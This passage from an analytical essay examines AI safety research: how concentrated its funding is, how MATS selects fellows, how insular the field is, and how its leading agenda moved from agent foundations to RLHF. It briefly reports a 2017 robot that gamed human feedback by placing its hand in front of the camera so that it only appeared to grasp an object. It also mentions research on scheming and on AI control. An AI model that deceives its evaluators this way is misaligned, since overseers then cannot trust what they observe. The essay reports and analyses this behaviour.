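| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 7 | 40 | 2.2% | 5 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 3 | 20 | 1.1% | 1 |
| Four smaller funders, squared separately | 7 | 1.3% | 1 | 33 | 1.8% | 1 |
| Total | 566 | 100% | about 5,400 | 1,852 | 100% | about 3,300 |

Coefficient accounts for nearly all of the score in both years. The US Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, which sets out when a merger threatens competition, classifies a market with a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five equal firms would score 2,000 and six would score 1,667. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal funders that would produce it, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 3 for 2026. Regulators chose the threshold for companies, so it is only a rough guide for grants.

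The index falls between the two years because the other funders expect to give $852 million, up from $157 million. Much of that increase is still a forecast. Manifund based its $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation on the foundation's announcement that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November the foundation had not published a list of them. Without that $250 million, the index for 2026 would be about 4,200.

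### Faults in the figures

Some of the money appears twice. For example, Coefficient supports the training organisation BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants. Astralis has no figure for 2025, although it had probably begun making grants by then.

Coefficient's own figures are also uncertain. Its $409 million for 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. If its own total of $351 million is correct, its share was 69% and the index was about 5,000. The $1 billion for 2026 seems to be for AI alone, because Coefficient reports biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026. However, Manifund's profile describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics. Even if Coefficient gave only half of the $1 billion, the index would be about 2,100.

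All these figures are for AI safety, which includes policy work and security as well as alignment research, so Coefficient's share of alignment funding could be higher or lower.

The largest omission is spending by frontier labs on their own alignment teams and by governments, for instance through the UK's Alignment Project. Adding about $650 million of such spending, spread thinly among many bodies, would lower the 2026 index to 1,800, and actual spending may well be higher. The omission matters a great deal to a researcher who is happy to work at a lab. A university group or non-profit that wants to set its own agenda cannot draw on a lab's internal budget, so the narrower count is more accurate for them.

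### Separate funders with the same donor

The index treats the funders in the table as independent, but Moskovitz gives through at least three of them. Tallinn was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant round, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). In 2026 Moskovitz joined him and supplied $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the main round, or 46%.

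Tallinn and Moskovitz also give through the Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which donors share evaluators and split the cost of grants. Habryka announced its first round, with $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz, in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). If all of Coefficient's AI money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, counting by donor instead of by organisation raises their share of the 2026 total to about 56% and the index to about 3,500.

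The index barely changes, but applicants lose some protection against a single donor's withdrawal. If Moskovitz stopped giving to AI safety, SFF's main round would lose nearly half its money and Coefficient would lose most of its own at the same time. Applicants still gain a second opinion, because SFF relies on part-time outside evaluators, who may recommend work that Coefficient's staff have rejected.

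The funders' grant evaluators also overlap. Zvi Mowshowitz, who evaluates grants for the Lightcone Commons, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) that he has taken part in SFF's process four times. The founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety grants.

### What Coefficient funds

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving called for more funders to enter the field. It acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provided "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money and that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it had been slow to act on the view that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been funding such research in the meantime.

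It added that some good projects, such as those of certain conservative groups working on AI policy, do not suit Good Ventures. Many of its leading grantees also want most of their money to come from elsewhere. If a grantee will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures give one more.

Coefficient estimated that it could direct outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as those Good Ventures would make with its next dollar. It made this estimate while seeking donors, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Coefficient was already advising more than 20 individual donors. A donor who simply follows its advice adds money to the field without independently judging which work to fund.

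It sorts its grants into three groups. The first helps people see what AI can do, and includes data on AI progress from the research group Epoch AI and tests of whether models can assist cyberattacks. The second pays for safeguards, such as Redwood Research's work on AI control, which looks for precautions that hold even if a model tries to defeat them. The third pays for scholarships, courses and training programmes.

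Its recent grants suggest that it backs more than one idea. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, whose founders doubt the labs' experimental approach. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, and $10 million to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. These projects rest on quite different views of what might work, so one dominant funder can sustain rival approaches if it wants to.

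The Resolution grant also shows how much the field depends on Coefficient. It is slightly more than all the other funders in the table gave in 2025 combined. Of those funders, only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expected to give that much in 2026, and either one would have needed most of its budget to fund the grant if Coefficient had refused.

Coefficient increasingly decides which questions people work on, as well as who gets to answer them. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that Coefficient's AI staff have shifted towards finding gaps in the field, recruiting founders and helping them set up organisations to fill those gaps. The staff closed one call for proposals to make time for this. An organisation founded this way may do excellent work, but it starts from the funder's view of what is missing. An outsider with a different view has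 to persuade a busy grantmaker to consider it.

Those grantmakers now decide quickly. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and Tsimerman's took 12 days from the first conversation. This leaves less time for scrutiny but lets individual grantmakers back ideas that a committee might have rejected.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

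A field that relies on a funder can suffer even if the funder chooses its grants well. The Future Fund made grants for the foundation attached to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It promised money to many non-profits connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good and has long supported AI safety. FTX collapsed in November 2022 after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had run it fraudulently. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that non-profits that had counted on the grants suffered, and that some grants were clawed back.

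Those projects lost support for a reason unrelated to their results. A shock like this can strengthen a field's existing favourites, because projects that the remaining funders already like are the most likely to survive. It also gives grantees a reason not to rely on one donor, even one whose judgement they trust.

### Money from Anthropic

The shares held by Anthropic's founders and staff could soon change these proportions. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic matches employees' donations by up to three to one.

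None of this money is certain. Transformer valued the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion in early 2026, and Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, put it at about twice that in October. Its value could fall just as quickly. According to Anthropic's securities filing, the pledge is voluntary and revocable, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

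Any estimate of how much would reach AI safety is a guess. If the founders set aside a tenth of the $112 billion for it and gave away 10% of that sum each year, AI safety would get $1.12 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient's figure for 2026. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe assumed that 10% rate in a widely read forecast. But wealthy donors have usually given away only 1% to 1.5% a year, as the political theorist Rob Reich points out in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. At that rate, AI safety would get between $112 million and $168 million a year.

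The effect on concentration depends on who decides how to spend the money. The table adds $1.12 billion to the expected total for 2026.

| Who decides on the extra $1.12 billion | Index |
|---|---|
| Coefficient | about 5,200 |
| One new funder | about 2,700 |
| Ten equal new funders | about 1,400 |

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Asterisk that he expects new donors to defer to organisations like his to some extent, but "well under 50 percent". He told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", though the two organisations have close personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders.

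An index of 1,400 would pass the American test for mergers, but all ten new funders would owe their wealth to Anthropic. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, quotes a prediction that such donors will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". On this view, they will pay for model testing, alignment research and voluntary rules that make Anthropic look responsible, and will give little to groups that want AI development to stop or slow down, such as PauseAI and MIRI. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies to do "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down".

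Donors who believe in Anthropic's strategy could favour alignment methods that work on the next commercial model over methods whose results might imply that nobody should build it. This wouldn't require anyone to act in bad faith, just as the sponsor in Holman and Bruner's model never had to change a researcher's mind.

The argument is plausible but untested, since donors have not yet given most of the money. Anthropic's employees may disagree with one another, and a donor might refuse PauseAI because they honestly think it is mistaken. Growth rates will be better evidence. If groups that call for binding limits on AI companies grow much more slowly over the next few years than other groups with similar records, the prediction will look right, though people will argue about which records are similar.

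Some organisations have rules to protect their independence. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies, while MIRI, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees. Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it gives away any stake it acquires in an AI company, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it pays people to study. The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest, because it owns a large part of OpenAI, whose models its grantees may study.

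### The case for several large funders

If much more money arrives, donors will have to choose between making Coefficient larger and building other funders of a similar size. The argument for building others is strongest where informed people would disagree. A single funder may give nothing to an agenda it considers slightly less promising than another, whereas a second funder with a different view would keep that agenda going. Kitcher's example of the four researchers showed why this can help the whole field.

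A single funder could divide its money to hedge against uncertainties it recognises, but not against its blind spots. Coefficient says that its teams hedge across different forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. With several funders, one programme officer's refusal would be less likely to close an organisation. The funders could also specialise, because a $100,000 grant to a beginner needs a quicker and more tolerant review than a $100 million grant to an established laboratory. Zvi expects large organisations that distribute other people's money to be cautious and to "make correlated mistakes", though as an evaluator for the Lightcone Commons he has an interest in the alternative.

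The main practical objection to a new foundation is that experienced grantmakers are scarce. Muehlhauser expected each new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and said that hiring one fewer usually leaves that money unspent for another year. Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned to. A new foundation might have to recruit from Coefficient, which would weaken the better-tested funder and bring its outlook into the new one. If the foundation hired less experienced people instead, they would probably make worse grants at first.

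A reader who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF doubted that the shortage was so severe. They named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why SFF's temporary evaluators could move millions of dollars in a month or two if grantmaking was so hard. Muehlhauser replied that some good organisations were short of money because they wanted funders other than Coefficient, some because they did not meet its standard for additional funding, and some because they were waiting for staff to assess them. He added that the new staff would spend most of their time planning and starting organisations, which takes far longer than judging applications.

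His reply explains why Coefficient wants to hire, but it also supports having other funders. If good organisations are waiting because Coefficient has no time to assess them, a second funder could fund them sooner, even if it used simpler methods of assessment.

Duplicated effort is a smaller problem. Two funders may investigate the same applicant, or each may fully fund the same project without knowing about the other. They can avoid most of this by sharing applications and splitting costs, though this takes some staff time.

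The most serious objection to having many funders is that a harmful project needs only one backer. Suppose each funder judges independently and has a 5% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one. The project's chance of getting money is 5% with one funder, 23% with five, and 54% with fifteen. But having more funders also helps good projects that are easy to misjudge. If each funder has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting such a project, it goes unfunded 40% of the time with one funder and 1% of the time with five.

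Which error matters more depends on the project. A bad grant for alignment theory mostly wastes money, so extra funders are probably worth the risk. A project that might speed up the development of dangerous systems deserves more caution. However, a single funder can still make a bad grant of this kind. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post said Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

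Funders could consult one another before anyone backs a risky project. But the figures for five funders apply only if they make mistakes independently. If all five hire from the same programmes and ask the same advisers, the others will probably also reject a good project that one of them misjudges, and its chance of going unfunded will be much closer to 40% than to 1%.

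## How people enter AI safety research and whom they work with

Newcomers to AI safety seldom deal with the large funders directly. Many enter through fellowships that those funders pay for, in which they do research for a few months under an established researcher. One of the best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London. In a report on its 2024 alumni survey, MATS thanked Coefficient Giving, grantors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and donors on Manifund for keeping it running. A fellowship that favoured one research agenda could influence researchers before they chose their own.

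### How MATS chooses fellows

About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme, according to its unsigned analysis of the selection process (MATS, 2026). A language model screened the applications and scored those that passed. About 600 people reached the final stage, where they applied to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and about 120 people received offers, or one in 18 of all applicants.

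The largest track is for people who run experiments on AI models. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* gives the formula for an applicant's score in this track:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Before adding up the score, MATS adjusted the mark for research skills according to how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they wanted. It kept the full mark for a direct match, but multiplied it by 0.85 for a looser match and by 0.6 for a distant one.

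Suppose two applicants each earn 80 out of 100 on every criterion, except that one earns zero for experience with research like the stream's. That applicant's total is 64, while the other's is 80. Full marks for research skills would raise the lower total only to 70.

It makes sense to look for relevant experience when a project lasts ten or twelve weeks. But the adjustment favours people who already work on what the current mentors study. It comes closer than any other step in the process to selecting entrants for a favoured idea.

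MATS also wants applicants to care about its mission. It tells them they should already be familiar with the main accounts of AI risk and advises them to get to know the alignment community. It expects fellows in the experimental track to be able to explain how their work would reduce the risk from frontier models. MATS does not require previous experience in AI safety, and it has accepted both undergraduates and senior industry researchers.

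These requirements select people who think advanced AI is dangerous, but not necessarily people who favour one way of making it safe. In the analysis, mentors who study models' internals gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while those who work on control and oversight preferred software engineering and soft skills. But the requirements probably discourage people who doubt that catastrophic risk deserves priority, and those people might be quick to notice a weak argument for prioritising it.

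### Who the mentors are and who chooses the projects

According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that programme had 100 mentors for its 120 fellows. The mentors came from frontier labs, non-profits such as Redwood Research, and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places. In autumn 2026, at least four streams in the experimental track belonged to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's stream had a group of mentors. MATS also listed as mentors at least three employees of Coefficient Giving, which has helped to fund the programme.

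MATS described its method of choosing mentors as a "chain of trust". Its staff choose advisers, the advisers choose mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their projects. MATS oversees every step, but its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they rely on people who are. The weakness is that an agenda no adviser takes seriously may never get a mentor, and without one it cannot get a fellow.

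Fellows often have limited freedom to choose their projects. In summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere proposed projects at a session run by Anthropic, and the researcher who proposed a project became its main mentor. Fellows could also suggest their own. They tried out projects for about a week and then stated their preferences. Some autumn streams warned applicants that "you should not expect to work on your own research idea". Others were more flexible, and one biosecurity mentor offered fellows wide latitude, subject to the mentor's agreement.

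Beginners usually learn more from a project their supervisor understands well, and many doctoral students start with one. But a fellow who starts this way may get their first paper, first collaborators and next reference all through work on the mentor's agenda. MATS found that 52% of fellows' presentations in its winter 2023–24 programme featured interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Many of those fellows presumably wanted to study it anyway, but the figure shows how far a single cohort can lean towards one subject.

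### Where the fellows go afterwards

MATS reports that it had trained 446 fellows by about the end of 2025, and that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, which is roughly 335 people. The field growth analysis counted about 1,100 posts in AI safety in 2025, so about three in ten people in the field would have been through MATS. By comparison, eight universities together trained a fifth of American professors with American doctorates.

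This rough estimate is probably too high, because the count of posts was probably too low and some alumni are students or independent researchers who hold no such post. A few months at MATS also influence fellows less than a doctorate would, and some fellows would have entered the field without the program. Still, few academic disciplines depend so heavily on one route of entry.

Fellows can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepts about 80% of those who do. MATS says people from the Anthropic stream often take long-term jobs at places such as Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI. About a tenth of alumni have co-founded organisations. MATS counts Resolution among these, so a programme with many mentors from the labs has also trained people who went on to develop ideas that compete with the labs' own.

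In the 2024 survey, 63% of alumni said they had met a research collaborator through MATS. One wrote that the most valuable part had been "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". This is an efficient way to learn a subject, but it would spread any mistakes those researchers had made just as efficiently. Only 72 people answered the survey, 46% of those asked, and people who had left the field were probably less likely to reply.

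Anthropic has its own fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows programme, which sometimes works with MATS. MATS describes one joint project in which fellows tested whether AI agents could exploit flaws in blockchain contracts. A company fellowship carries a greater risk of lock-in than MATS does, because one employer can choose the fellows and projects and then decide whom to hire. An applicant whom Anthropic's mentors reject at MATS can still apply to other MATS streams.

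### References, coding tests and later performance

If mentors choose people for their connections, those people should do no better than others once they arrive. The analysis of MATS selection offers weak evidence on this, because its samples are small and it appears to be an internal working document.

Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 could name two referees. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, by MATS, used an AI model to sort the referees into eight types. Of the eight, having a referee from an AI safety organisation best predicted whether a stream would rank the applicant.

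Mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 fellows, so the analysis used an earlier cohort to test whether references also predicted performance. The table shows the average ratings out of 10 that mentors gave 86 fellows, grouped by four types of referee. A fellow with two types of referee appears in two rows.

| Type of referee | Fellows with one | Their average rating | Average rating of the rest |
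|---|---|---|---|
| Academic in another science or engineering field | 9 | 7.90 | 7.38 |
| AI safety organisation | 32 | 7.65 | 7.31 |
| AI industry | 21 | 7.19 | 7.52 |
| Academic in AI | 40 | 7.18 | 7.67 |

Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation did slightly better. But MATS's reviewers had scored 59 of the fellows before admission, and those scores accounted for 18.3% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The figure was still 18.3% after adding whether each fellow had a referee from a safety organisation.

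The reviewers may have already noticed whatever the referees knew, since their scores covered motivation to work on AI safety. It's also possible that a well-placed referee helps an applicant get in without revealing anything about ability. A sample of 59 is too small to show which explanation is right.

The ratings are also a poor measure for this question. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explains that mentors rate fellows on their knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, as well as on technical skill and research. People already in the community have an advantage on the first two, even if their research is no better.

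The results for the coding test were similar. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher coding score 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But among those who became fellows, coding scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings in any of the three cohorts examined.

This does not show that coding ability is useless, because only fellows received ratings. A weak coder who won a place must have had other strengths, which would hide much of the benefit of coding well. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* warns of a related problem in its own comparison, where all 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection.

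Predicting who will do well is difficult in other professions too. *A Critical Disconnect*, a study of emergency medicine trainees by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, states in its title that selection factors "lack correlation with intern performance". At MATS, everything in the application together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

The analysis recommended giving the coding test less weight or dropping it, and telling mentors which applicants have safety referees. The second recommendation is harder to defend. If having a safety referee adds no information beyond the reviewers' scores, pointing it out to mentors mainly helps applicants who already know people in AI safety.

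### Shared beliefs and informal review

Before fellowships grew to their present size, many people came to AI safety through online forums, student reading groups and career advice from effective altruist organisations. Prize competitions and forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive also influenced which problems newcomers thought mattered. These routes brought in people whom universities had overlooked, but newcomers learned the community's assumptions along with its research questions. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites critics who argued that ties to effective altruism and related movements had made AI safety ideologically uniform and closed to outsiders.

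Researchers also developed their own ways of publishing. In the alumni survey, the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers discuss one another's work. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site, people must earn the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

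Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that ideas in the field lack proper scrutiny, and that "groupthink may be mistaken for truth", because researchers, funders and lab employees in the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, homes and friends. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, is part of that circle.

The article quotes researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with research on ape language some 50 years ago. They feared that people worried about dangerous AI would read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as the ape researchers had. They also observed that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming. Danchev and colleagues' results on overlapping teams are a reason to take this complaint seriously, but the overlap does not show that any particular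 result about scheming is wrong.

### How separate safety is from ethics

Co-authorship gives a more systematic picture of who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety researchers write papers with people in AI ethics, which studies current harms such as biased decisions. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed them to 6,442 using a search for 216 keywords and a check by a language model. They classed a paper as safety if it matched only safety keywords, ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They classified authors in the same way.

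They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. About 83.1% of these links joined researchers on the same side. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had chosen co-authors at random from both groups combined, only about half of their links would have stayed on one side.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors that connect safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these chains. They write "5% of papers" in the abstract, but the result is for authors. A high share is expected, because people with many co-authors lie on most chains in any such network. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains.

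Only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each side were connected by five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is better evidence of separation. But the separation is far from complete. Just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both sides, although a single paper could be enough for an author to be labeled "mixed".

The study does not measure how narrow alignment research is. It treats everyone in safety as one group, so a link between someone who studies models' internals and someone who proves theorems about ideal agents counts as a link within the group. A field with ten rival alignment agendas and a field with one could both produce the 83% figure. The data also omit forum posts and preprint-only papers, where much alignment research appears. The network leaves out anyone with only one paper, including many newcomers.

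### Supervisors and neglected methods

Bo and colleagues studied how researchers come to avoid research with human subjects, surveying 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewing 17. Some junior researchers described pressure from above. One student's mentors opposed working with human subjects. Another student's adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores, and the student planned to fit their own interests into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. A third, in a highly theoretical group, feared that colleagues would dismiss studies of people as "woman" research.

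Practical obstacles mattered more to most respondents. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), they rated lack of time 2.6 on average and lack of funding 2.3. Effects on careers and on publication averaged only about 1. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another could not carry out a $300,000 study of people after losing a grant. A field can therefore neglect a useful method simply because a cheaper one produces papers sooner.

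Technical researchers reported working with other disciplines less often than other participants. Most participants came through a single conference on safe and ethical AI, and those who agreed to interviews were probably more interested in human research than their colleagues. The interviews show that supervisors sometimes discourage a method, but not how often this happens across the field.

### The case for a close-knit field

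One professor told Transformer that, until recently, most academics considered worries about AI's existential risks "very fringe". The few people who took those risks seriously had to rely on one another for advice, money and jobs. They might have done very little if they had waited for universities to approve of their questions.

Close ties also save time. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and the head of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models, told Transformer that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. An independent researcher recruiting a team said that choosing people he already knew was much easier than vetting strangers. Apollo's head also doubts that his organisation would exist without MATS, because founders need to know and trust each other and the programme gave them the chance to do so.

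Formal peer review also has problems. Overworked reviewers in machine learning increasingly have ChatGPT review papers for them, and one major conference has publicly condemned the practice. People who know the subject may find more errors by arguing over a paper in detail on a forum than a careless official reviewer would.

These are good reasons to share work early and to hire quickly when a project cannot wait, but weaker reasons to let only insiders check the results, since an outsider can read a draft the day it appears. A researcher who is hiring can reasonably rely on a friend's word that a candidate works hard, but the friend's agreement with a theory adds little evidence for it if the two of them learned it from the same mentor.

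### What a study of hiring in alignment would need

None of this amounts to a map like the one Wapman and colleagues drew for American professors. A similar map would require a year-by-year list of everyone who has worked in alignment, including those who left, with the university, fellowship and mentor that trained each person and every later employer. Researchers could then rank organisations by where their trainees found jobs, as others have ranked universities.

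Such a ranking would show only how concentrated training is. To study ideas as well, the researchers would have to record each fellow's research agenda before the fellowship, at the end of it and several years later. They would also need the applications of people who were turned down, to tell whether a shortage of fellows with rival ideas arises because mentors reject such people or because they never apply. Finally, the researchers would have to follow people whose agenda had failed a fair test, to see whether those who abandoned it kept their careers.

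MATS already has some of this information, because its analysts had application data from five cohorts. It would be useful to compare people who narrowly made the final 600 in summer 2026 with those who narrowly missed. The two groups had nearly the same scores, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to one group having had a chance at a place.

Another comparison could help show whether mentors change fellows' research directions or select people who already share their own. Applicants now rank the streams, and some will narrowly miss their first choice and join a stream with a different agenda. If most of them are still working on the second agenda five years later, the training probably changed their direction. If most have gone back to the first, mentors have less influence over ideas than the concentration of fellowships suggests. The analysts used anonymised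 records, so MATS might be able to let outsiders do the same.

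## How alignment's leading agenda moved from theory to training on human feedback

Most of the agendas that fellows now learn from their mentors differ from those alignment research began with. In the mid-2010s the field's best-known programme was agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical work on the nature of goal-directed reasoning, which its supporters wanted to understand before anyone built a very capable AI. Within a few years most of the field had turned to experiments on neural networks, especially training on human feedback. Critics say that careers and company money drove the change, while many researchers who switched say they followed the evidence.

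### Agent foundations at MIRI

MIRI, the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, did most of the early work on agent foundations. Ngo (2026) recalls in *What just happened?* that Nate Soares of MIRI explained its approach in 2015 by asking what researchers still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler.

One such problem was logical uncertainty, or how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical claim that it has had no time to check. An example is the claim that a certain digit of pi, too remote for any computer to reach, is a 7. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it gives the claim a probability of either 1 or 0, whereas a sensible person would say 10%. An AI would face the same difficulty if it had to predict the behavior of a complicated program, such as its successor, without running it.

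In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a solution called logical induction, which treats probabilities as market prices. If a contract that pays $1 when a given digit is a 7 cost 15 cents, a trader could sell one for each of a thousand digits, collect $150, and expect to pay out about $100 once somebody had computed the digits. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can keep making money like this while risking only a limited sum. It is far too slow for practical use, but MIRI developed it to clear up a confusion.

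In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to review several of MIRI's papers. The reviewers found limited progress, comparable to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, partly because MIRI had drawn attention to AI risk early.

A year later an outside machine-learning researcher reviewed logical induction very favourably. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall, but thought MIRI's work had some chance of being extremely valuable. It gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017, about $2.65 million over two years in 2019 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020, bringing its total funding for MIRI to about $14.6 million.

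Open Philanthropy spent twice as much on a single grant to OpenAI, $30 million over three years from 2017. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its head, Holden Karnofsky. Both were about to lead the work on human feedback, so they might have undervalued MIRI's rival approach, though Christiano had written agent foundations papers himself.

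MIRI judged its research more harshly than its funder did. In 2017 it started a new line of research and kept the results secret by default because it feared they would speed up AI development. At the end of 2020 it reported limited progress and began looking for a better strategy. In early 2024 it said alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and made policy and public communication its priorities. Its agent foundations team left that year.

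Lack of money doesn't explain this retreat. Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI came in 2020, and in 2021 an anonymous investor gave MIRI $15.6 million in cryptocurrency. The secrecy makes the failure hard to learn from, because outsiders cannot tell which ideas MIRI tried or why they did not work.

### How training on human feedback works

People can usually recognise a good answer even though nobody can write a formula for one, and training on human feedback uses this ability. For a language model, this training has three steps.

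1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people choose the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The developer uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

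If the reward model gives two answers scores of *a* and *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). For example, it predicts that people will prefer an answer with a score of 2 to one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. If people actually prefer it 90% of the time, training widens the gap between the scores to about 2.2.

In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty from each answer's score to keep the model close to the one produced by the first step. The penalty is a constant multiplied by the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become. With a constant of 0.1, an answer that scores 3 but has become 20 times as likely counts as about 2.7. Without a penalty, the model may start giving strange answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

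Christiano, Amodei and four colleagues introduced the modern form of training on human feedback in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They worked with video games and simulated robots, so they did not need the step in which a language model imitates written answers. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behavior and chose the better one. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took one person less than an hour.

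One of the project's robots also learned to fool the people judging it, because its training rewarded what looked right to them. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

| Author of the 2017 paper | Later posts |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment at OpenAI; founded the Alignment Research Center; head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute; OpenAI's nonprofit board from September 2026 |
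| Jan Leike | Moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024 |
| Tom Brown | Lead author of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3; co-founded Anthropic |
| Miljan Martic | Worked on DeepMind's technical safety team |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind, later its chief AGI scientist |
| Dario Amodei | Led OpenAI's safety team and then its research; co-founded Anthropic and runs it |

Half of the authors ended up at Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who helped apply the method to language models, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, then to the UK AI Security Institute and then to Resolution. A handful of people thus brought the method to all three leading companies, and two of its developers went into government.

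### How the method attracted staff and computing power

Around 2018, Christiano, Irving and Leike each had a proposal for supervising systems more capable than people. Christiano wanted to combine many AI systems, each trained to imitate people, into a more capable one. Irving wanted two systems to argue in front of a human judge. Leike wanted AI assistants to help people judge work they could not judge alone. All three justified training on human feedback as a step towards better methods, but Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, those methods never came.

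Alignment became one of the arguments for building bigger models, because human feedback was not much use while language models were too weak to follow instructions. Irving recalled that his team struggled with this for a while and then decided to "make the language models stronger". Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values with people. He later led the scaling up of GPT-3's training to 10,000 graphics processors.

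The commercial value of training on human feedback became obvious in 2022, when OpenAI described InstructGPT, which it had trained this way. OpenAI's paid raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. A company could therefore improve its product without paying to run a model a hundred times larger.

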